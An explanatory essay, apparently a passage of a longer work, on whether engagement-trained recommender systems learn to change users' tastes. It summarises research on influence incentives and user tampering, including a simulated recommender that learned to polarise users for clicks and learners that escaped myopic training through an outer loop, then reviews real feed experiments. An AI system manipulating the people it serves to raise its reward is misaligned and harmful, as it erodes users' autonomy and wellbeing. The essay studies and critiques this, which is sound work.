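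The model has four quantities. Each item is worth v on average to the deliberative self while its interest lasts, and the time could have earned W elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that the deliberative self is still interested. There is also a probability p that the item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. If the user opens the app, then on average:

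session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items she watches while still interested. The second covers the items she watches afterwards because she is hooked, each of which gives her no benefit and lowers her welfare by W. She stays away if her welfare would be negative.

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9. The deliberative self then wants 10 items on average and gains 0.5 from each, or 5 in all. The platform now makes its feed more moreish and changes nothing else:

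| Chance of being hooked (p) | Items per session | Welfare per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

Between the first row and the third, sessions grow by 40% while welfare falls by 80%, but the platform sees only the longer sessions. It could have reached the same 14 items by making videos that held the deliberative self's interest for longer, with p at 0 and q at about 0.93, and welfare would then have risen to 7. Because session length is the same in both cases, even a platform that wanted to help its users could choose the wrong one. If it kept going that way, engagement would climb until the user suddenly quit.

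A platform can learn more by counting visitors as well as minutes. Suppose a second user's time is worth 1.2 per item elsewhere. She would gain 3 from the original feed but lose 1.8 with p at 0.8, so she would leave, and the visitor count would fall. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest adding breaks. Breaks give users who are merely hooked a chance to leave, while those who are still interested carry on, so many departures at a break suggest a moreish feed. In the model, autoplay has the opposite effect because it makes the deliberative self less likely to regain control. The shorter Netflix sessions without autoplay fit that account, but the trial did not measure whether people were better off.

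Moreishness is not always bad for the user, since up to a point a video's moreishness and its value to her can rise together. The model assumes that what the user wants on reflection is what is good for her. But Nora may plan to watch only documentaries, keep drifting to comedy, and be wrong about which is better for her. The model also holds v, q and p fixed unless the platform changes the content. Past viewing therefore never alters what the user wants, and the platform can lengthen sessions only by changing the feed.

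## Why training for engagement rewards changing the user

In the model of the impulsive and deliberative selves, a platform can lengthen Nora's sessions only by changing the feed, because her tastes stay fixed. If her tastes can change, the platform can also lengthen her sessions by shifting those tastes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned of this in *Human Compatible* (2019), arguing that a system rewarded for clicks gains by making its users easier to predict.

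Suppose Nora wants only cooking videos on half of her evenings and only football on the other half, and the feed can't predict from her log which she will want. Whether it puts cooking or football first, she clicks about half the time. If she came to want true crime every evening, she would click almost every time the feed put it first. The feed would get nearly twice as many clicks, though she might enjoy her evenings no more than before. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe Russell's worry that the system might learn to choose items partly for their long-term effects on the user's interests and beliefs.

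### A reward that changes with the person

Engineers often describe a recommender that learns over many steps as a Markov decision process. At each step the system observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the action affects the next state. The standard version has one fixed rule for assigning rewards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the rule change along with the person. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process has five parts:

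- a set of states, s, such as what the feed has shown and what the user clicked
- a set of cognitive states, θ, that the person can be in
- a set of actions, a, such as the videos the feed could show next
- a transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of each next state and next cognitive state
- a reward function for each cognitive state, R_θ(s, a, s′), which scores a step as a person in that cognitive state would score it.

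A person's cognitive state θ includes anything that affects their evaluation, such as beliefs and emotions, so θ can change without a change in preferences. Carroll and colleagues think that a new belief or a full stomach should generally not count as a change in the reward function. They add that current methods for learning what people want cannot cleanly separate such changes from changes in preferences.

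Because the same person can score the same step differently at different times, a designer has to decide which scores count. One option is the real-time reward objective, which scores each step by the person's cognitive state at that step:

U_RT = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ₂(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The sum covers H steps, where H is the optimisation horizon. A recommender that learns to maximise total clicks uses this objective even if nobody chose it, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time. Nora's true-crime clicks in March count in full, although she would not have made them in September. The paper compares this objective with seven others that use different scores.

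In its main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. In that natural state, Bob scores exposure at −100 and being left alone at +10. As a conspiracy theorist he scores exposure at +100 and being left alone at −100. The totals are:

| Steps counted (H) | Always expose Bob | Never expose Bob |
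|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

The first exposure gives a reward of -100 and each later one gives 100, so exposing Bob is the best policy when the horizon is at least three steps. In his natural state, Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist. But the total reward includes his objection only once and his approval after he has changed at every later step.

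Even if these numbers are right, Carroll and colleagues point out, they show that the system made Bob better off only if one can add up a person's satisfaction over time and compare the scores of the earlier and later Bob. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. The paper also gives an example with exactly the same numbers in which Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the first nudge, but once she has more energy she wants the nudges to continue. Many people would object to what happens to Bob and welcome what happens to Diana, so the reward structure alone isn't enough to determine whether a change is bad. The difficulty of comparing scores doesn't weaken a feed's incentive to change its user, though, because training adds Nora's September clicks to her March clicks whether or not they are worth the same to her.

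Real-time reward can favour influence that the person doesn't want either before or after it changes her. In another of the paper's examples, a person in her original state gives a score of 5 when the system leaves her alone and 0 when it influences her. Once influenced, she gives 25 and 20 respectively. She prefers being left alone by 5 points in both states, but influence keeps her in the state where she scores everything 20 points higher. Over three steps, leaving her alone gives a total of 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping gives 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A similar problem would arise if a feed could turn Nora into someone who clicks more on everything.

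### When the best policy has to change the user

Carroll and colleagues define an influence incentive by comparing the best policies with a baseline in which the system does nothing. If ξ is the sequence of cognitive states the person passes through, the objective creates an influence incentive when

P(ξ | π*) ≠ P(ξ | π_noop)

for every best policy π*, where π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. If even one of the best policies leaves the person's development as it would have been, there is no influence incentive.

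This definition covers side effects. If an objective rewarded a system for choosing at random, and random choices changed people, the objective would create an influence incentive even though changing people did nothing to raise the reward. An influence incentive therefore doesn't imply that the system or its designers are trying to change people. The definition also depends on what counts as doing nothing, which is hard to say for a feed that must show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as a recommender's default, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

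The paper's first theorem gives a condition under which a long horizon makes influence optimal. It applies to a simplified setting with two cognitive states, in which no action has a random outcome. The person starts in the first state, one action moves her to the second, and she can never go back. Suppose the system's highest possible average reward per step, over an endless future, is greater if she is in the second state than if she stays in the first. Then, for any long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward moves her to the second state.

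This is because the feed loses only a limited number of clicks while changing Nora's tastes, but keeps gaining clicks afterward. If it lost 500 clicks during the change, and she then made two more clicks per session, it would make up the loss after 250 sessions. This result doesn't follow from the theorem if the new Nora would click no more than the old one. The theorem also covers only the best policies, and real training may not find one.

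### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans analyze the same problem with causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to show what affects what. Squares stand for the system's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, and circles for everything else that matters, such as the record of recent clicks.

To show that the click record isn't enough, they describe two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, and the other clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but the first student is more likely to read an article about federal politics if it offers one now. The diagram therefore needs another circle for interests the recommender can't observe, with an arrow into it from each recommendation, since what people read can change their interests.

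A recommendation can lead to reward in two ways. It can get a click by suiting the user's present interests, which is what the designers want. Or it can change those interests, which affects later clicks and so later rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* if the system can raise its expected reward in the second way. They say that a system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, its trained policy would recommend something different from what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on interests. The first condition is necessary for the second but doesn't guarantee it.

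Researchers have proposed remedies for a related problem, in which a system tampers with its own reward function, but most of them don't carry over. They require that the data the system observes reveal nothing about a user's hidden interests, and a recommender has to learn from data that do. Designers could adapt one remedy by modeling the user's interests at the start and rewarding the system for the clicks this model predicts, instead of the clicks the system gets. But if Nora took up gardening on her own, the feed would keep serving the tastes she had in September.

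### A recommender that learned to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested whether a learning system would use tampering when it could. Their simulated recommender made 30 recommendations to a user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and received a reward of 1 for each click. It trained on five users. The "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds.

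In the simulation, recommendations could also change users' preferences. When the recommender showed a left-wing user a right-wing article, her chance of clicking on left-wing articles tended to rise, up to a limit of 75%, and the reverse held for right-wing users. The rule simplifies a finding by Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018) that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarisation.

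A rough calculation shows how polarising a user could increase clicks. Suppose each opposing article multiplies the strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by 1.1, a figure chosen here for illustration. Thirty left-wing articles would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. If seven right-wing articles came first, they would get only 0.7 clicks, but they would raise her chance of clicking on left-wing articles from 40% to the 75% limit. The remaining 23 articles, all left-wing, would then get about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

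The recommender used Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will eventually lead to. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a basic version because, unlike the versions that large platforms would need, it provably converges on the best policy. They ran the trained system 10,000 times with each user. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session trying left-wing and centrist articles to identify the user's type. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, although these got few clicks. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The simulation gave it no way to shift the centrist user's preferences, so it showed him what he liked. The same three phases appeared with users who were not included in training.

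A much cruder recommender got about as much engagement. It chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this troubling, because training kept producing the polarising policy even though a policy not designed to polarise would have done almost as well. But it also means that deliberate polarisation added little engagement, so if real feeds were like this one, a company could give up the polarising policy without losing much.

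### Why a shorter horizon is not a full cure

If long horizons reward influence, an obvious remedy is to shorten them. Carroll and colleagues identify two ways this helps. A system can't learn a strategy that takes ten steps if its training counts only five. And even when influence is possible, a short horizon may end before influence gains more reward than it loses, as it does for Bob at two steps.

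But a system with a short horizon also ignores later losses of engagement, as with the shocking clip that would put Nora off the app the next day. The paper's example is clickbait, a headline or thumbnail that gets a click by promising more than the item delivers. Clickbait gets more clicks than honest news at first, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, so a system with a longer horizon favours news. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons, and Carroll and colleagues report that its test succeeded. In the paper's example, however, a system that plans for a fixed number of steps still shows clickbait at the last one, because it has no future clicks to lose.

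Lengthening a recommender's horizon to get rid of clickbait may reward slower ways of influencing users. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender that can also encourage addictive use, which takes many steps to raise engagement. The system favours clickbait when the horizon is short but switches to encouraging addiction when it is long. The designer may find no horizon that avoids both.

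Lengthening the horizon can also create an incentive to influence the user and then remove it. In one of their constructed cases, leaving the person alone earns a reward of 1 at every step. Influencing her earns -10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, with the reward falling by 1 each step after that, as it might if she took up a fad and slowly tired of it. After five steps, influence has earned 4 in total and inaction 5. Influence leads by 10 to 6 after six steps and is still ahead by 19 to 15 after fifteen, but inaction leads again by 16 to 15 after sixteen. A horizon of six to fifteen steps therefore rewards influence, while shorter and longer ones don't. Someone who tested only a very short and a very long horizon would miss the problem.

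### How an outer loop reveals a hidden incentive

It can also be hard to make a system myopic. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied learners that were supposed to consider only the present step. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. A feed can cause it by changing what its users like, or by driving some users away and attracting others. Either can make later clicks easier to predict. Such shifts can also be good, as when a collision-warning system changes its own data by preventing crashes.

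Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if causing the shift would improve performance. It is *revealed* if the learner would discover this with enough training, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it acts to cause the shift. Myopic training is meant to keep the incentive hidden, because all the benefits of the shift come later.

One test of this uses a game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises its reward at the next step by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. A myopic learner should still defect, because it considers only its immediate reward. Cooperating is like a feed giving up some clicks today to make a user more likely to click tomorrow.

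With ordinary myopic training, learners almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second process that adjusts the training. They used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best-performing fifth and randomly varies every learner's settings. In large populations, the learners then often cooperated. Each learner still trained only on its present reward, but one that happened to cooperate often also collected the benefits of its earlier cooperation, so it scored well and the outer loop copied it.

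One kind of Q-learning sometimes failed the same test even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time, although it was set to ignore future rewards. Because it rarely changed its behaviour, it usually cooperated just after it had cooperated, when rewards were high anyway, and it credited those rewards to its current choice. Setting the horizon to one in the code therefore does not guarantee myopic behaviour.

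A proposed remedy, called context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment. A learner that acts in one copy for a later benefit soon moves to another, so the benefit goes to the next learner to arrive. In the simple tests, context swapping reduced cooperation nearly to the level of ordinary training, except in some small populations, where cooperation still reached as much as 20%.

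In the simulation of a news recommender, showing a user an article always increased her interest in its topic, and users became more or less loyal to the service depending on how much the top article interested them. Adding the outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster and typically ended up as a single type. The outer loop caused more change than ordinary training only among recommenders with accuracy above about 60%, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't learn the strategy of changing users. Context swapping was not effective in this simulation.

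### Users who were built to move

All of these experiments use simulated people whose preferences the researchers programmed to change. They therefore give little evidence about whether real people's preferences can be changed in the same way, as the researchers largely acknowledge. Krueger and colleagues emphasise that shift happens in their news simulation "by construction" and claim only that an outer loop can increase it. Kasirzadeh and Evans write that their environment was highly abstracted and contributed less to understanding how tampering would appear in a real setting. In a follow-up thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) designed rewards to encourage a simulated recommender to manipulate political opinions, but he says he is not trying to prove that this is happening now or that current methods make it possible.

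A system can also have an incentive to change users but never learn to act on it. To learn that showing Nora true crime in October raises her clicks in March, a system would have to separate that effect from everything else that happened to her over five months, using records of users who differ from one another in ways it can't observe. Krueger and colleagues point out that this learning problem may be too hard, or that simpler improvements, such as better predictions, may matter more. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender had an easier problem, with three sources to choose from, a session of 30 steps and a method certain to find the best policy eventually. Carroll and colleagues say it remains an open question whether real recommenders that use reinforcement learning discover harmful long-term strategies.

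These objections weaken any claim that feeds are already doing this. They leave the argument about the objective mostly intact, because that argument is conditional. If a system can change a person so that they engage more, and the later gain outweighs any engagement lost while making the change, then maximising engagement over a long enough period favours making it. Better algorithms don't solve this, because they are better at finding such strategies. The most important questions are whether real people's tastes can be changed in this way, by how much, and with how much lost engagement, and no simulation can answer them.

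### What feeds are trained to do

The argument applies most directly to systems that plan over many steps, which some large platforms have built. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite Facebook's 2018 and 2020 work on reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Cai and colleagues on using reinforcement learning to increase user retention in a "billion scale" short-video recommender. Retention means getting users to come back, so a system trained for it is rewarded for what happens after the current session.

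The ranking scores that X and Meta describe for their feeds are closer to myopic. They measure the expected response to one item and don't include its later effect on the user's tastes.

But a company may choose the weights for such a score based on longer-term results. Suppose it gives two versions of its feed to different groups of users for three months and keeps the version whose users spend more time on the app. If that version won partly by shifting its users towards genres that people watch for longer, the company has selected for preference change, even though nobody intended it and each version was optimizing only for the next item. The comparison works like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Because users stay in the same group throughout, any change a version causes in its users affects its own results, which is what context swapping tries to prevent. Krueger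 and colleagues did not study product tests, and a test lasting a few days would pick up much less of this effect. Still, a published scoring formula can't establish that a feed is myopic without information about how the company chose the weights and how long its tests ran.

Feeds of AI-generated videos give the system more possible actions without changing what it is rewarded for. This could weaken or strengthen the incentive to change the user. An ordinary feed may run out of good videos for someone with an unusual interest, such as medieval cooking, and gain by shifting her interest to a genre with more supply. A feed that could generate endless videos on medieval cooking would gain less by doing so. But it could also generate videos that bridge two tastes. A series on famous poisonings at banquets, for example, might lead her from cooking to true crime even if no human creator had made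 one. In the terms of the theorem, generation could raise the best reward available without changing her, the best reward available after changing her, or both. The company would also be the author of the videos as well as their curator, so message-based criteria would apply to any claims in them, though still not to the order in which the feed showed them.

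## What experiments on real feeds have found

Trials on real people can show how far a feed changes its users. Researchers usually assign people at random to different versions of a feed and compare the groups afterwards. Most trials measure political attitudes, and only a few measure tastes like Nora's. A commonly measured outcome is affective polarisation, or hostility towards supporters of the opposing party. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards those supporters from 0 to 100.

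Many trials report effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. On a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to ahead of about 54% of it. Estimates usually come with a 95% interval, a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. If the range includes zero, the trial has not clearly shown an effect.

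### Switching the algorithm off

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to test the effects of removing the ranking algorithm from people's feeds (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). More than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part. For three months, a randomly chosen group on each platform got a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, while the rest kept the usual one.

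The change had large effects on what people saw and did. Guess and colleagues found that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. But the researchers found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

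In a companion experiment on Facebook, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues kept the algorithm but cut what people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third, also for three months. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, reports that polarised or extremist attitudes did not fall as predicted. Removing reshared posts made no difference to political attitudes either, according to a Niskanen Center podcast interview with Andrew Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

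### Switching it on

Everyone in the Meta trials had already been using an algorithmic feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also studied people who had not. In the summer of 2023, they recruited active American users of X and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed, either the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, for about seven weeks. The researchers ran the trial without X's help, and 4,965 people completed it.

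Before the experiment began, 1,206 of these people had been using the chronological feed. Comparing those who had to switch to the algorithmic feed with those who stayed gives the effect of turning the algorithm on. The same comparison among the 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic feed gives the effect of turning it off. The table shows both effects in standard deviations, with 95% intervals for the clear ones.

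| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02 |
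| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

None of the effects in the last column differs clearly from zero, although that comparison had three times as many people. About 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed.

To look for an explanation, Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in their algorithmic and chronological feeds. In the algorithmic feed, conservative posts were about 20% more common, liberal posts 3% more common, and posts by political activists 27% more common, while posts by news organisations were 58% less common. People who switched to the algorithm also became more likely to follow conservative activists. As a result, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage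 points higher in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched (interval 2.6 to 15.5). If they had later turned the algorithm off, they would still have seen posts from accounts they had found through it.

This could be why switching the algorithm off did so little, but the trial does not establish that. People had chosen their original feed themselves, and those who seek out a chronological feed may react differently to the same posts. Adjusting for age, education and other background characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but it could not rule out differences in personality. The shift also seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, and the trial covered only one platform during one summer.

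It is also unclear how much of the shift was in preferences rather than beliefs. Participants ranked policy areas by importance, which is fairly close to saying what they want from a government. But their views on the investigations and the war depend heavily on what they believe to be true. X's algorithm chose which posts people saw, and many of those posts made claims, so some participants may have been persuaded by what they read.

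### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) kept X's algorithmic feed but changed the position of hostile political posts. They built a browser extension that intercepted the feed and sent it to a large language model. The model counted how many of eight features each political post expressed, such as hostility to the other party, opposition to cooperating with it and support for undemocratic practices. They classified a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features.

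The trial took place in July and August 2024, during the US presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. Participants used their normal feed for three days, and the changes then ran for seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for half of them, which cut their exposure by 91% compared with the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts from their own political side, which raised exposure by 23%.

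Piccardi and colleagues surveyed participants the day after the trial. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group (interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). These differences are about as large as the change in Americans' average feelings over three years. In short surveys inside the feed, people also reported less anger and sadness when hostile posts were rarer, and more when they were more common. These emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey.

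Both intervals come close to zero, and nobody checked whether the warmer or colder feelings lasted beyond a day. The researchers also selected people whose feeds contained at least 5% political or social content. An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warned against overgeneralising from people with politics-heavy feeds at the height of an election campaign. The expert also thought the study helped reconcile the mixed results of earlier trials, because it targeted animosity directly, whereas several of those trials had only changed how often people saw the other side's views.

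Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience of X, even though software that moved some posts in their feeds had slightly changed their feelings about millions of people.

### Recommendations on YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of their four experiments, participants saw an opening video and then chose each following video from four options, up to five videos in total. For some participants, three of the four options took the same side as the video they had just watched. Others got two options from each side.

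The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory that recommendations lead people to steadily more extreme material. Participants were randomly assigned to watch a sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. The four experiments had 8,883 participants, and Penn CSSLab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* reports that they watched for an average of 23 minutes before the final survey.

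The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but they had no detectable polarising effect on attitudes. The opening video did affect the attitudes of people with moderate views, even within one session. Liu and colleagues stress that they cannot rule out effects from long exposure or on small, vulnerable groups.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts (bots) instead of human participants. They compared what 125 real people, most of whom watched far-right channels, had watched with what YouTube's recommendations would have given them. For each person, four bots watched the first 60 videos in the person's viewing history, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos.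 Another always took the top recommendation in the sidebar, a third picked sidebar videos at random, and the last picked at random from the homepage.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real people had chosen. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost vanished from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but lasted longer on the homepage.

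Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences. They give a bot a copy of a person's viewing history and treat the difference between what the person and the bot then watch as the person's preference. But years of earlier recommendations may have helped form that preference, and this method cannot show whether they did. Because a bot has no tastes that could change, the study measures where YouTube leads a viewer with a given history, but not whether the viewer's preferences would change in the process.

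### Podcasts and the range of a person's tastes

The best evidence on taste comes from Spotify. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a two-week experiment in spring 2019 with 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a shelf called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. In one group, the shelf held ten podcasts that a model had picked for each listener, based mainly on the music they played. The other group saw the ten podcasts most popular among people of their age group, gender and country.

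Personalised picks raised the average number of podcast streams by 28.9%, give or take 3.8 points. Nearly all of this came from more people trying a podcast at all. Among those who did, listening covered a narrower range of categories. Holtz and colleagues measured this range with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ s_c ln(s_c)

Here s_c is the share of a person's streams in category c, and ln is the natural logarithm. Someone who listens only to true crime has an entropy of 0. An even split between true crime and comedy gives 0.69, and one among four categories gives 1.39. Average entropy was 11.5% lower in the personalised group, but the two groups of listeners were not quite comparable because personalisation had drawn in people who would otherwise not have listened. For people who would have tried a podcast in either group, Holtz and colleagues estimate that entropy fell by 0.07 (interval 0.06 to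 0.08). Listeners' choices also became less similar to one another.

If the shelf changed what people wanted, it should also have affected what they played elsewhere in the app, where the experiment changed nothing. Streams from outside the home screen did rise by 10.5%, and their entropy fell by 3.3%. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations can affect preferences. A simpler explanation is also possible. A listener who follows a podcast from the shelf may play its next episode from her library, which would increase her listening outside the home screen even if her tastes had not changed beyond that one podcast.

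The effects shrank quickly after the two weeks, and some disappeared. This happened outside the home screen too, which counts against a lasting change in taste. But the later comparison is less reliable, because Spotify briefly removed the shelf and then gave everyone the personalised version in late May, so the control group started getting the same treatment. The exposure was also small, much less than Nora's forty true-crime videos in a month, because the list never updated and the shelf disappeared as soon as someone played or followed a podcast.

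Other trials disagree on whether personalisation narrows what people consume. Holtz and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Claussen and colleagues in online news, which found that personalisation reduced the variety of news each reader consumed, including in parts of the site without personalised content. They also cite a 2019 experiment by Lee and Hosanagar on product sales, which found that recommendations either didn't change the variety of products each shopper bought or slightly increased it. The studies used different algorithms and defined variety differently.

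### From behaviour to preference

Researchers could not observe preferences directly in any of these trials. They had records of what people watched, played or followed, and answers to survey questions. The data from after the Spotify trial come closest to showing what people choose when offered the same slate again. Surveys avoid the problem that choices depend on the slate, but their answers mix beliefs with wants. They also record how a person feels that day, so a feeling thermometer rating can reflect lingering anger about a post.

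The length of the trials limits which effects they can detect. Liu and colleagues' participants watched for less than half an hour, the reranking lasted a week, and the Meta trials ran for three months. If a feed moved its users' opinions by 0.02 standard deviations a month, the total after seven weeks would be about 0.03, too little for the X trial to detect, since its combined estimate has a margin of almost 0.09 on either side. At the same rate, the total would reach almost 0.5 after two years. But an effect that fades as soon as the feed changes back, as the podcast effects seem to have done, would never build up this way.

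Users also shape their own feeds during a trial by following accounts, skipping videos and searching. A trial that randomises the feed therefore measures the combined effect of the algorithm and users' responses to it. This combined effect is the right quantity for deciding whether to adopt a feed, but it makes it hard to tell how much of a change the algorithm caused by itself.

### When everyone's feed changes

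A trial changes the feeds of a few thousand people on a platform with millions, so nearly everyone they follow keeps posting as before. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that the Meta trial could not capture how ranking affects what people write. If angry posts reach more readers, some writers will produce more of them. People with a chronological feed and people in the control group both still read those writers, so comparing the two groups would miss this effect of the algorithm.

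*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) studied this kind of interaction in experiments with hundreds of people. The rankings changed in response to participants' activity, so one person's choices could affect what others saw. The paper concludes that rewarding engagement in such rankings amplifies extremism. The rankings were built for the experiments, so the results don't show how strong the effect is on a large platform.

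*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed for all users would reduce engagement by an average of 1.5 retweets per user. Gauthier and colleagues found an effect in the same direction. But in about a third of the months examined, the estimate showed engagement rising, so the result of a trial lasting a few weeks could depend on when it ran. The estimate covers only retweets, not attitudes or tastes.

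Larger trials are difficult to arrange. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, notes that testing a platform's features generally requires the platform's cooperation, which it rarely gives. Researchers can work without the platform's cooperation by using browser extensions or paying users to change a setting, but only with people who agree to take part.

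### Two readings of the null results

One reading of the null results is that feeds have little power over what people think. Adults form their political views over many years, and a feed is one influence among family, work and other media. People also choose much of what they see. Liu and colleagues made recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own and still found almost no change in attitudes. The Meta trials were large and changed people's feeds substantially for three months. If algorithms were polarising users quickly and strongly, signs of it should have appeared in these trials.

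The other reading is that the trials removed the algorithm after it had already changed users. If Nora switched to a chronological feed in March, she would still like true crime and follow the true-crime accounts she had found over the winter. A trial that started then might find no effect, even though the feed had changed her. Gauthier and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the Meta result. They add that experiments in which people left Facebook, and so also lost the accounts they followed, did find political effects, including reduced polarisation in a 2018 experiment. But leaving Facebook removes much more than an algorithm, including friends' posts and the time spent reading them.

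The X trial supports the second reading for opinions on current issues, because switching the algorithm on had an effect and switching it off did not. That reading cannot explain all the null results. Liu and colleagues added slant to what people saw, so their result reflects short exposure or resistant attitudes. On X, affective polarisation did not change when the algorithm was switched on or off. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the X researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities, which might take much longer than a few weeks to change.

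The null results on partisan hostility are weak evidence about whether feeds change tastes in entertainment, because party loyalty is among the most settled attitudes people have. A feed that cannot make a Democrat dislike Republicans more might still lead someone to like a genre they had never tried.

### Whether a feed learned to change people

A myopic feed can change people as a by-product, so even a clear effect on users would not show that a system had learned to cause it. To show that, researchers would need evidence that training favoured certain choices because of how those choices changed users. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition requires a comparison with a system trained on users whose interests stay fixed, and none of these trials made one.

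On Spotify, the model predicted which podcasts people would follow. Its picks stayed the same throughout the two-week trial, so it could not learn from any change they caused in that time. In the reranking trial, the researchers decided which posts to move. On X, the algorithm raised engagement and shifted opinions at the same time. This could happen if the shift in opinions led to more clicks, but also if conservative activists wrote posts that got more clicks and readers' opinions moved as a by-product.

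In the reranking trial, showing people more or fewer hostile posts had no significant effect on how often they visited X, how long they stayed or how often they shared and liked posts. If making people more hostile doesn't make them use the platform more, training for engagement gives a recommender no incentive to do it. But the test was not very sensitive. The group that saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in its control group, and the trial was too small to determine whether that difference was due to chance.

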